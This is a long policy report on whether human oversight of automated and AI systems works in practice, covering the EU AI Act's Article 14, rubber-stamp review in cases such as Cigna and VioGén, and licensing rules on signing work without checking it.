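Technical standards are meant to make the Act's general wording more precise. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of these standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

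Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, prEN 18229-1 covered oversight along with logging and transparency. The draft that went out for comment in May 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. DIN published the German edition of prEN 18229-3, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the comment period ended on 7 October.

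The new draft covers some of what Article 14 omits. It has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time. It distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It has no clause devoted to the overseer's location or to manual operation.

The standard is also unlikely to contain the numbers that a water regulator might want. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the Serbian listing for the same project, describes the standard as not specific to any sector and aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market. A standard that must also cover recruitment software can't set how many pumping stations one person may watch. It could require the provider to calculate how quickly a person would have to react to a fault, and to show that a person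 can react that quickly.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard may skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. In that case they will deal with the comments in the next version, so the first version could be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

Article 14 applies to a utility's software only if the software is high-risk, and the European Commission has read the infrastructure category narrowly. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set three conditions. The system must be intended as a safety component. It must serve digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And its user must be a critical entity, an operator of essential services that a member state has designated under the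 EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

A safety component, for this purpose, is a part that directly protects the infrastructure or people from physical harm, for instance by detecting danger or triggering a safe stop. Software that only informs people or makes operations cheaper does not count, and neither do tools used only for cybersecurity. The Commission also considers backup systems. If a mechanical relief valve would prevent a burst whatever the software did, the software is less likely to be a safety component.

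Because of the condition about critical entities, the same controller can be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at another. A provider may not know whether its customer is a critical entity, because critical entities don't have to reveal their status. The Commission responds that a utility that is a critical entity can demand compliance in its purchasing contract.

The draft gives examples on both sides of the line:

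| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | Safety component in water distribution |
| Predictor of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Safety component in water distribution |
| Grid anomaly detector that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Monitors critical functions |
| Demand forecaster that optimises the grid | No | Core safety functions are separate |
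| Tool that warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several, and it does not act by itself |
| Maintenance predictor for gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently |

If the demand forecaster is wrong, the grid runs less efficiently but its protection still works. But when the grid anomaly detector misses an anomaly, the people deciding whether to shut something down lack a warning they needed.

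The tool that predicts outages is harder to place, because it also detects anomalies and informs people who make critical decisions. The European Commission excludes it from the category because a false warning creates no outage. That is true, but operators who have come to rely on the warnings may do nothing when the tool misses a real fault. Another excluded system, which finds anomalies in grid data "so that they are checked by the human operator", is almost indistinguishable from the detector classed as high-risk.

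These exclusions also fit poorly with the Commission's general rule that human involvement does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk. Yet in the grid examples, the Commission gives weight to the fact that the tool only adds to the options of an operator who makes the decision. A tool could then fall outside Article 14 because an operator makes the decision, and that article would not require anyone to check whether the operator can question the tool's output.

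Some lawyers think the term "safety component" can be read more widely. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the consequences of a malfunction can make something a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the political agreement of May 2026 narrowed the term for products whose AI functions only assist users or optimise performance, provided a failure would not create health or safety risks. A pump controller sold to save electricity could burst a water main if it failed, so its provider should not assume that describing its function as "optimisation" is enough to keep it outside the term.

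The infrastructure category excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, although it could include those in the purely electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and kept its consultation open until 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. Even the final text will not be legally binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act will use it as their starting point.

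### Dates, existing systems and fines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July (DPO Centre, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to infrastructure and the other areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The late standards were one reason for the delay. The amendment is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

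Many systems will be exempt even then. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, must bring their existing systems into line by 2 August 2030. A private utility that buys a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for many years without meeting Article 14, so it has a reason to buy early and update cautiously. Pumps and control systems last a long time, so this exemption may matter more in infrastructure than in recruitment or lending.

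Once the rules apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence, another compliance vendor. National authorities can also order a provider to withdraw a dangerous system that does not comply. But an authority first has to prove a breach, which is fairly easy if a utility has assigned no overseer and much harder if it has assigned a trained engineer who has full authority but too little time.

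### The utility's three arrangements under the Act

Article 14 may well not apply to the invented utility. Its controller is already in place, and if the utility is a private company, the controller is exempt as an existing system until it is significantly redesigned. It is unclear whether continued learning from new data would ever count as such a redesign. The provider probably describes the product as a way to optimise dosing and pumping, and that stated purpose largely determines whether it counts as high-risk. The member state may also never have designated the utility as a critical entity.

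But if the utility is a critical entity, buys a new controller in 2028 and relies on it to keep pressure within safe limits, with no independent backup, the controller is very likely a high-risk system. Splitting it into a forecasting module and a control module would not change this, since the European Commission treats modules that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

The engineer who approves 288 settings a day from a single station would meet most of the formal requirements. She has training and authority, she can reject any setting, and the provider can give her a stop button and a page about automation bias. However, she has little time to review each setting. An authority could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that pace, or that the utility has failed to give her the necessary support, but the law sets no numerical limit it could cite.

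Overseeing the pumps from a desk in another country is in some ways easier to defend under the Act than under the national rule in the example. The national rule requires an operator who controls the pumps, and the person at the desk does not. Article 14 requires only someone who can monitor the system and step in, so a person watching forty stations could qualify if they had good alarms and a reliable stop function. Neither article would require the utility to keep anyone near the pumps as a fallback.

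The technician who turns valves on instructions from an earpiece is an overseer only if the utility assigns that role. The controller remains high-risk even though a human turns the valves, and someone else can oversee it from a desk. As an employer, the utility must tell the technician and any workers' representatives about the system before using it at the workplace. It does not have to give the technician an independent pressure reading or a way to question an instruction, because Article 14 requires its five abilities only for the people assigned to oversight.

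## Do human reviewers correct the machine in practice?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the data protection test of meaningful human involvement both depend on a person noticing when the machine is wrong. Regulators, journalists and researchers have gathered evidence on how often people do. Little of it concerns water or electricity, and most comes from offices, police stations and hospitals. Reviewers there read a recommendation and accept or reject it, much as the utility's engineer does with pump settings.

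### Recruiters who read the top of the list

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on automated hiring in the UK. It drew on evidence gathered from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to a law firm's note with the same title (Carter, 2026).

At these employers, software typically scores each candidate's answers and skills tests, and a hiring manager views the scores on a dashboard and picks who goes through. Most of the employers considered this decision support because a person made the choice, but the ICO disagrees in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

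In the ICO's case study, a manager uses software that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but reads the green ones first, reviews some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

The neglected candidates, those with red scores, most need a reviewer. If the software wrongly gives a weak candidate a green score, somebody will probably find out at the interview. A strong candidate with a red score never reaches the interview, so the employer doesn't learn of the mistake.

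The ICO does not say how many of the employers worked this way, and SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that they took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical. In a government survey cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% said they check significantly, and only 2% reported no oversight. The recruitment findings still give reason to doubt such answers, because the employers in that study would presumably have said they check too.

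### Override rates and review times

Several public agencies have used software that recommends and a human who confirms. Where figures exist, the humans nearly always agree.

The Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. The woman's level of police protection depends on this risk score. Officers can raise the score by hand if they see a greater danger. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) repeats the 2014 figure and cites a suggestion that officers are less likely to question the score when their workload rises.

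Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. About a hundred staff act as validators, who confirm or change the risk level. Around 2021, an official in the justice department estimated in an interview with AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decisions matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". The department confirmed that nobody outside it had audited the system in eleven years.

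In Poland, job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff changed fewer than 4% of the profiles, and they had to give a reason only if they disagreed with the software. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. If a clerk enters an answer differently to get a different profile, the clerk has influenced the outcome, but the records show no override. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, the organisation, professional standards, the technology and the limits of human attention all shaped how staff supervised it.

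Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that an algorithm at Cigna, a US health insurer, picked out claims where the test did not match the diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that the doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about forty hours at that pace.

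Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Its account is hard to reconcile with the review times, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. One patient kept appealing until an independent doctor read his record and found his blood test justified, and Cigna then paid. Few people go that far, and Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of these refusals.

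Review time is therefore good evidence at the extreme. The 95% figures are much harder to interpret. A 2014 official report, also described by AlgorithmWatch, implies that RisCanvi had rated 43% of the inmates who did not reoffend as medium or high risk. Validators who change about one result in twenty can't be correcting most of those ratings. But they don't know who will reoffend either, and the department has since adjusted the thresholds to reduce false alarms. ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a profile of a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, describes the tool as about as accurate as human experts. If so, validators who disagreed with it more often might only have added their own mistakes.

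US probation officers can override the risk category that a federal assessment tool assigns, but *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that their overrides did not improve the tool's predictions.

### Two calculations

A reviewer who receives 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and takes no breaks has 28.8 seconds for each. That may be enough to compare a pump setting with a fixed limit, but it is far too short to review a medical file. According to an article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group, Cigna's targets in early 2022 allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. Some of its doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Even at that pace, a reviewer would finish only 120 of the 1,000 cases in a shift.

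Suppose the software is wrong in one case in 200, and a diligent reviewer catches half of its errors without ever rejecting a correct recommendation. The reviewer would then override 0.25% of recommendations, or 2.5 in 1,000 on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of no overrides in 1,000 cases is 0.9975^1000, or about 8%.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Expected overrides in 1,000 cases | Chance of none |
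|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 0.7% |
| Half | 2.5 | 8% |
| One in ten | 0.5 | 61% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

An inspector who finds no overrides in a reviewer's shift has some reason for suspicion, but about one diligent reviewer in twelve would have the same record. Ten such shifts give stronger evidence, because a diligent reviewer should make about 25 overrides in that time and would almost never make none.

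That conclusion holds only if the software is wrong once in 200 cases. If it is wrong once in 20,000, the same reviewer would average 0.25 overrides in ten shifts, and would most likely make none. So the inspector has to know the software's error rate, and the usual way to estimate it is to count the errors reviewers report. A careless reviewer therefore makes the software look better than it is, which makes the low override rate look reasonable. A low rate alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is approving everything without looking.

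### What people do with advice known to be wrong

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

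Explaining the machine's answer to reviewers may not help them much in correcting it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Other researchers have found automation bias to be much rarer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put it at about 7% among pathologists, whose performance generally improved with AI support. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but the paper notes that there were few cases and that the way time pressure was simulated may have affected this result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, 3.9%. Both groups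 more often made the opposite mistake of discounting correct advice.

The tasks were too different to compare these percentages directly, but the results show that deference to machines is not a fixed human trait. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers an explanation. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is a fair criticism of the older evidence, but it doesn't apply to the mammography results, because those participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

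The most useful study for thinking about override rates comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system, which was programmed to be fair for some and to discriminate for others. According to a conference summary of the work, the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whichever system they had. They did not prevent the discrimination, because they rejected fair and unfair advice equally often. An auditor who saw them reject nearly half of all recommendations would probably still be impressed.

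In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct a mistake if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The procedure in the Polish job centres also made disagreement more work, because only disagreement required a reason.

### Supervising an AI agent

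In these studies, people judged one recommendation at a time. AI agents carry out whole tasks and hand over finished work, so the supervisor has more to check and fewer natural points to check it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on this.

Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent fault, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

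Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with usable results. For 34 of the 43 faults they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Heart rate and similar measurements did not distinguish the faults participants fixed from those they missed, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether people had fixed the silent fault. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the difference must be the time needed to make the repair, so the figures don't prove that people would have caught more faults by working more slowly. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking.

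More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold more widely, a utility would do better to choose an overseer for their knowledge of pumps than for their experience with AI agents.

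The experiment also bears on the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. The participants knew from a warning that the agent's code could pass the checks and still be wrong, but they missed most of the silent faults. The experiment had no comparison group without the warning, so it may have helped a little. The hiring managers in the ICO's case study had likewise been trained to review everyone.

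### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require such oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies therefore provide little protection, yet they make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because it can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. If the algorithm then harms somebody, the overseer takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

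On this view, a useless reviewer is worse than none, because without the reviewer the agency might have had to fix the software or stop using it. According to the Ford School, his department, Green repeated the practical part of the argument to the Financial Times in February 2025, saying that human overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review.

Some reviewers do correct the machine. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Green concedes that the staff there overrode many of the algorithm's errors. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they also made the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children smaller than it would have been under the algorithm alone. Unlike the technician with the earpiece, the staff who take these calls have a reason to doubt a score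 that doesn't fit, because they also have the caller's account of what is happening to the child.

Human discretion has also made outcomes worse by adding racial bias. The same summary describes judges in Kentucky who ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and judges in Virginia who gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. These judges were trained and had full authority to disagree.

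Allegheny County is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people can never oversee an algorithm, but Green's argument doesn't depend on that claim. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency adopts it. The county's staff might well pass such a test, but Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a case, would fail it. The objection is strongest against rules that accept a reviewer's presence as proof that the review works, and weak against an organisation that has measured what its reviewers catch.

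### Planting errors to see who catches them

An employer can measure this as the experimenters did, by slipping recommendations it knows to be wrong into the normal stream of work and counting how many the reviewer rejects. This gives a catch rate without anyone needing to know how often the software errs by itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) supports the general approach, arguing that the quality of oversight can be measured from how people behave. It also argues that overseeing a machine gradually erodes the skills oversight needs, which is a reason to repeat the test every few months.

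The employer must also count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. A reviewer who rejects 45% of the wrong recommendations and 45% of the right ones isn't telling them apart, so the review adds nothing. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected unfair and fair advice at roughly these rates.

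Measuring a reviewer's catch rate reliably can take months. If a reviewer catches five planted errors out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%. With fifty out of a hundred, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. But the software in the calculation above makes only five errors in a shift of 1,000 cases, so planting ten in one shift would triple the number of errors. A reviewer who keeps finding mistakes will probably start looking harder. Planting one error per shift avoids that, but planting a hundred would then take about five months of working days.

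The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that this worry is justified. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is what one would expect if a visible mistake briefly makes people alert. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Practice may explain some of that. If feedback explains the rest, planted errors could improve reviewers as well as measure them, although the measured rate would then be higher than the rate on days without tests.

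The choice of errors matters even more. In the same experiment, participants fixed from 8% of silent faults on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A utility that wanted a good score could plant pressures that any engineer would recognise as absurd. Even an honest tester can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, so the test may miss the dangerous ones.

Planted errors are also riskier in a waterworks than in an office. If the engineer approves a planted command that would burst a main, something has to stop it from reaching the pump. The utility could use a simulator, but she would then know it was a test. It could instead mix false requests into her normal screen and block any she approves, provided the block never fails and never stops a real command. The false requests and the readings displayed with them would have to look genuine, which is easy while the software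 is her only view of the station. An independent pressure gauge would make her a better overseer, but the tester would then have to falsify that reading too or choose commands that are wrong for the station's real condition at that moment.

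## How have licensing laws dealt with people who lend their signature?

An employer can plant errors to find out whether a reviewer reads what she approves, but it may prefer not to know if careful review costs more than a signature. US engineering law has rules against signing off on work without reviewing it, and US prosecutors have pursued mortgage companies and radiologists for doing so. In all of these cases, a person was supposed to check other people's work, and no AI was involved.

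### The engineer's seal

Each US state licenses its own engineers, who mark finished plans with a personal seal. An engineer may seal work only if he or she was in responsible charge of it, which the *Model Law* (2023) defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) drafts the *Model Law* for states to copy.

The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design, and to have exercised professional judgment in everything the plans contain. The client should also be able to presume that the engineer they hired is the one providing the service.

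Sealing unsupervised work is an offence even when the design is sound, partly because most clients can't check the calculations. They rely on the seal as evidence that a competent person was in control, and without that control the seal is false even if the drawings are good.

*Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, states that the engineer should take an active part from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them does not count as responsible charge. Data protection law is less strict, because a reviewer can meet its test of meaningful human involvement by properly examining a finished recommendation.

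The engineer doesn't have to be in the same building as the people doing the work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) quotes its older rule, which allowed supervision "face to face or by other means of communication". The supervision had to cover research, planning, design and fieldwork as well as the finished product. The current rule drops the word "employee", so an engineer can apparently supervise people who work for another firm. It instead requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it.

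According to PDHonline, which sells courses to engineers, sealing work they did not supervise is among the most common violations in the disciplinary decisions that state boards publish in their newsletters.

The best-known disciplinary case over an engineer's seal followed the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the roof, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but nobody there had calculated whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural plans, as well as the firm's certificate to practise. Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but a state appeals court ruled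 in 1988 that an engineer who seals plans cannot pass the responsibility to someone else. The case involved negligence rather than the sale of a seal, but the missing check was discovered only because the walkways fell.

### Designs produced by AI

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025 that makes engineers responsible for decisions based on AI output. They may not use AI to work outside their own competence, must check its results independently before using them, and should document the methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, which reproduced the statement in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), sent it to engineers and surveyors in January 2026 with a letter explaining that it was not part of the state's law or rules. North Carolina's board approved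 its own *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which require an engineer who uses AI to keep responsible charge over all aspects of the work.

It is unclear how these texts apply when AI produces a whole design. Suppose an AI system designs a pumping station from a one-page brief, and an engineer checks every calculation independently. The NCEES statement seems to allow this, since it describes the engineer's job partly as "overseeing and validating". Alabama's rule seems not to, because the engineer did not make the design decisions. A thorough independent check may be enough if the only aim is a station that works, but the stricter rule is better if the aim is also to have a person who knows why the station is built as it is and can say what will happen if somebody changes it.

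### Bank staff who swore to files they hadn't read

In 23 US states, a lender that wants to take a borrower's home usually asks a court for judgment without a trial. Its main evidence is an affidavit, a sworn statement by somebody with personal knowledge of the loan. In *Foreclosed Justice*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Cox (2010) explains how mortgage companies abused this procedure. Fewer than 6% of the homeowners in Maine who needed legal help could get it, so in most cases the judge saw only the company's affidavit.

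Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer who defended homeowners in Maine as a volunteer, noticed that Jeffrey Stephan had signed several documents in one case. Stephan worked for GMAC Mortgage, where his title was "Limited Signing Officer". When Cox questioned him under oath on 7 June 2010, Stephan admitted that he checked the figures against a computer screen but did not know how they got there. He did not look at the attached documents, and he did not appear before the notary who certified that he had.

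Stephan signed about 10,000 documents a month. ABA Journal puts this at 1.5 minutes per document, but that would take 250 hours a month. In ordinary working hours, he had closer to one minute for each.

According to Mother Jones (2010), Cox posted the transcript to an email list for consumer lawyers, and a Florida lawyer's blog then called Stephan the "New Robo Signer". GMAC asked the court in Maine to penalise Cox for sharing the transcript and to stop him from sharing it further. The court refused and penalised GMAC instead. In September the company halted evictions and sales of repossessed homes in 23 states.

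In 2006 a Florida judge had already found that GMAC submitted false testimony of the same kind, sanctioned it and ordered it to prove that it had changed its practices. GMAC filed a policy directive from its legal staff but continued the same practices. The employee who had given the false testimony later became head of the document signing department and Stephan's supervisor.

The mortgage companies described the false affidavits as technical defects in cases where the borrower was in default, which was probably true of many loans. But Cox estimated that the companies lost more than 75% of the time when his project's volunteers and the local legal aid lawyers opposed these requests for judgment. He also cited a newspaper report that GMAC had begun foreclosure three times on an Ohio mortgage that was not in default.

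Other companies did much the same. The HUD Office of Inspector General (2012), the watchdog of the US housing department, examined 21 Wells Fargo loans and found that staff had signed the affidavits for all 21 without verifying the facts. It picked the loans at random but did not design the sample to support statistical estimates. Even so, 21 out of 21 is hard to blame on a few careless employees. The Real Deal's *Bank execs were responsible for improper foreclosures, HUD says* (2012) reports that Wells Fargo gave untrained signers titles such as "vice president of loan documentation". Some signers had told managers that they could not handle the workload, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*.

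In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states settled with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. Under the terms listed in HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012), the companies had to provide $20 billion in relief to borrowers, mostly by reducing or refinancing loans, and pay $5 billion in cash. They also had to stop robo-signing and employ enough staff. An independent monitor could fine them up to $1 million per violation, or $5 million for some repeated ones.

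People who had lost their homes received $1.5 billion of the cash. Kim (2012), in *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal*, puts their number at about 750,000, which works out at $2,000 each. American Banker noted that only Citigroup had to take a charge, so the others had presumably already set the money aside.

The settlement didn't penalise the people who had signed, though it left criminal prosecution open. Publicity alone had not ended the practice. In 2011, a year after Stephan's testimony, a New York judge threatened to sanction HSBC's chief executive over mortgage documents bearing the signature of a suspected robo-signer. A monitor with power to fine was a better remedy than Florida's in 2006, which had relied on GMAC's assurance that it had changed.

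### Radiologists who signed other people's readings

Radiologists routinely read scans from a distance. In ghost reading, also called ghost reporting, a radiologist signs a report on images that he or she has not personally interpreted, which misleads the doctor who receives it about who did. American Medical News (2004) reported that members of the American College of Radiology feared one US-trained radiologist might sign for a roomful of readers abroad with unknown training. The College later called ghost reading "unethical and likely fraudulent" and said it should be strictly prohibited. *ACR White Paper on Teleradiology Practice* (Silva, Breslau and colleagues, 2013) proposed changing "likely" to "definitely" because a court had since convicted a radiologist.

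That radiologist was Rajashakher Reddy, whose Atlanta company read scans for hospitals in the southeastern US. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), he signed over 70,000 reports in eight months. That is about 290 a day, including weekends, which is almost exactly the number of requests the invented water utility's engineer gets from a single pump. Assistants who were not doctors had written most of the reports. Computer records showed that Reddy had opened images fewer than 5,900 times, so he could have looked at no more than about one study in twelve. Staff also used his password to sign reports while he was on flights without internet access.

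When investigators demanded the viewing records, Reddy told employees to destroy them and make new ones. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison for fraud, fined $15,000 and ordered to pay $919,000 in restitution. Becker's Spine Review's *Georgia Radiologist Arraigned on Fraud Charges* reports that he had already paid an $85,000 fine in 2007, after admitting that he let assistants perform medical procedures in Alabama. The false reports date from May 2007 onwards, so the earlier fine did not change how he used assistants.

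In the second case, The Radiology Group, another Atlanta company, sent scans to contractors in India, who wrote draft reports for US radiologists to check and sign. The company and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, admitted in a 2024 settlement in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (*Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal*) that the radiologists had sometimes not checked the drafts. An employee identified only as Radiologist A signed over 100,000 reports. He approved one scan of an abdomen and pelvis in under 16 seconds. A CT scan has at least fifty images and can have more than a thousand, so he had less than a third of a second per image even if this one had only fifty.

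The company knew this was happening. It began timing its radiologists in 2017, found Radiologist A's times "notably short" and asked him for more realistic ones. He continued as before, and hospitals repeatedly complained that he had failed to mark urgent findings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States* adds that some of the company's radiologists signed more than 10,000 reports in a single month, the same rate as Stephan.

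The case began when a former director of operations and a radiologist, who had both worked for the company, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false bills and keep part of the money recovered. The government can claim three times its losses and doesn't have to prove intent to defraud, because reckless disregard for the truth is enough. The bills were false because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, requires doctors to certify that they personally provided the service and does not pay for work done abroad.

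The company and Lalaji agreed to pay $3.1 million and are each liable for the federal share, about $2.7 million. They blamed a rogue employee whom they eventually dismissed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. When the newspaper asked whether the company still sent scans abroad, Lalaji replied that all scans were "officially interpreted" in the US by qualified radiologists, which does not rule out drafts written abroad. Such drafts can be lawful, but Reed Smith, a law firm, advises that the radiologist who signs must always read the images independently.

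Nobody has published a count of patients harmed by The Radiology Group's reports. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice said trial testimony linked two deaths to unlicensed readers who had missed heart failure at Alpha Diagnostics, a Maryland X-ray company. The company had copied or forged doctors' signatures rather than borrowing them, but the patients were in the same position as Reddy's.

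### Licences, records and liability for the firm

| Case | What exposed it | Consequence for the signer | Consequence for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt walkways | A fatal collapse | Loss of licence | Loss of certificate to practise |
| Mortgage affidavits | A volunteer lawyer's questions | None in the settlement | $25 billion, shared by five companies |
| Reddy | Image-viewing records, at trial | Prison, fine and restitution | The signer was its president |
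| The Radiology Group | Two insiders | Dismissal, according to the company | $3.1 million, with the chief executive also liable |

A personal licence is less of a deterrent than one might expect, since Reddy and Radiologist A both had careers to lose. A licence also makes a signature more valuable, which makes it more tempting to sign work done by lower-paid people. Reddy's assistants cost a fraction of a radiologist's salary, and his name let him sell their reports.

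A licensed signer can refuse for a reason that an employer has to take seriously. The Wells Fargo signers complained about their workload, but they had no professional rule to cite and the bank could easily replace them. An engineer asked to seal plans improperly can tell the employer that doing so would be an offence, and that any other engineer who sealed them would commit the same offence.

The most useful evidence in the radiology cases was the records of the work itself, because a signature shows only that somebody approved a report. Reddy's signing record looked like that of a very productive doctor until prosecutors compared it with how often he had opened the images. His attempt to replace the viewing records is a strong reason to keep a copy outside the firm's control. The Radiology Group's records survived, but they did not help patients while only the company saw them.

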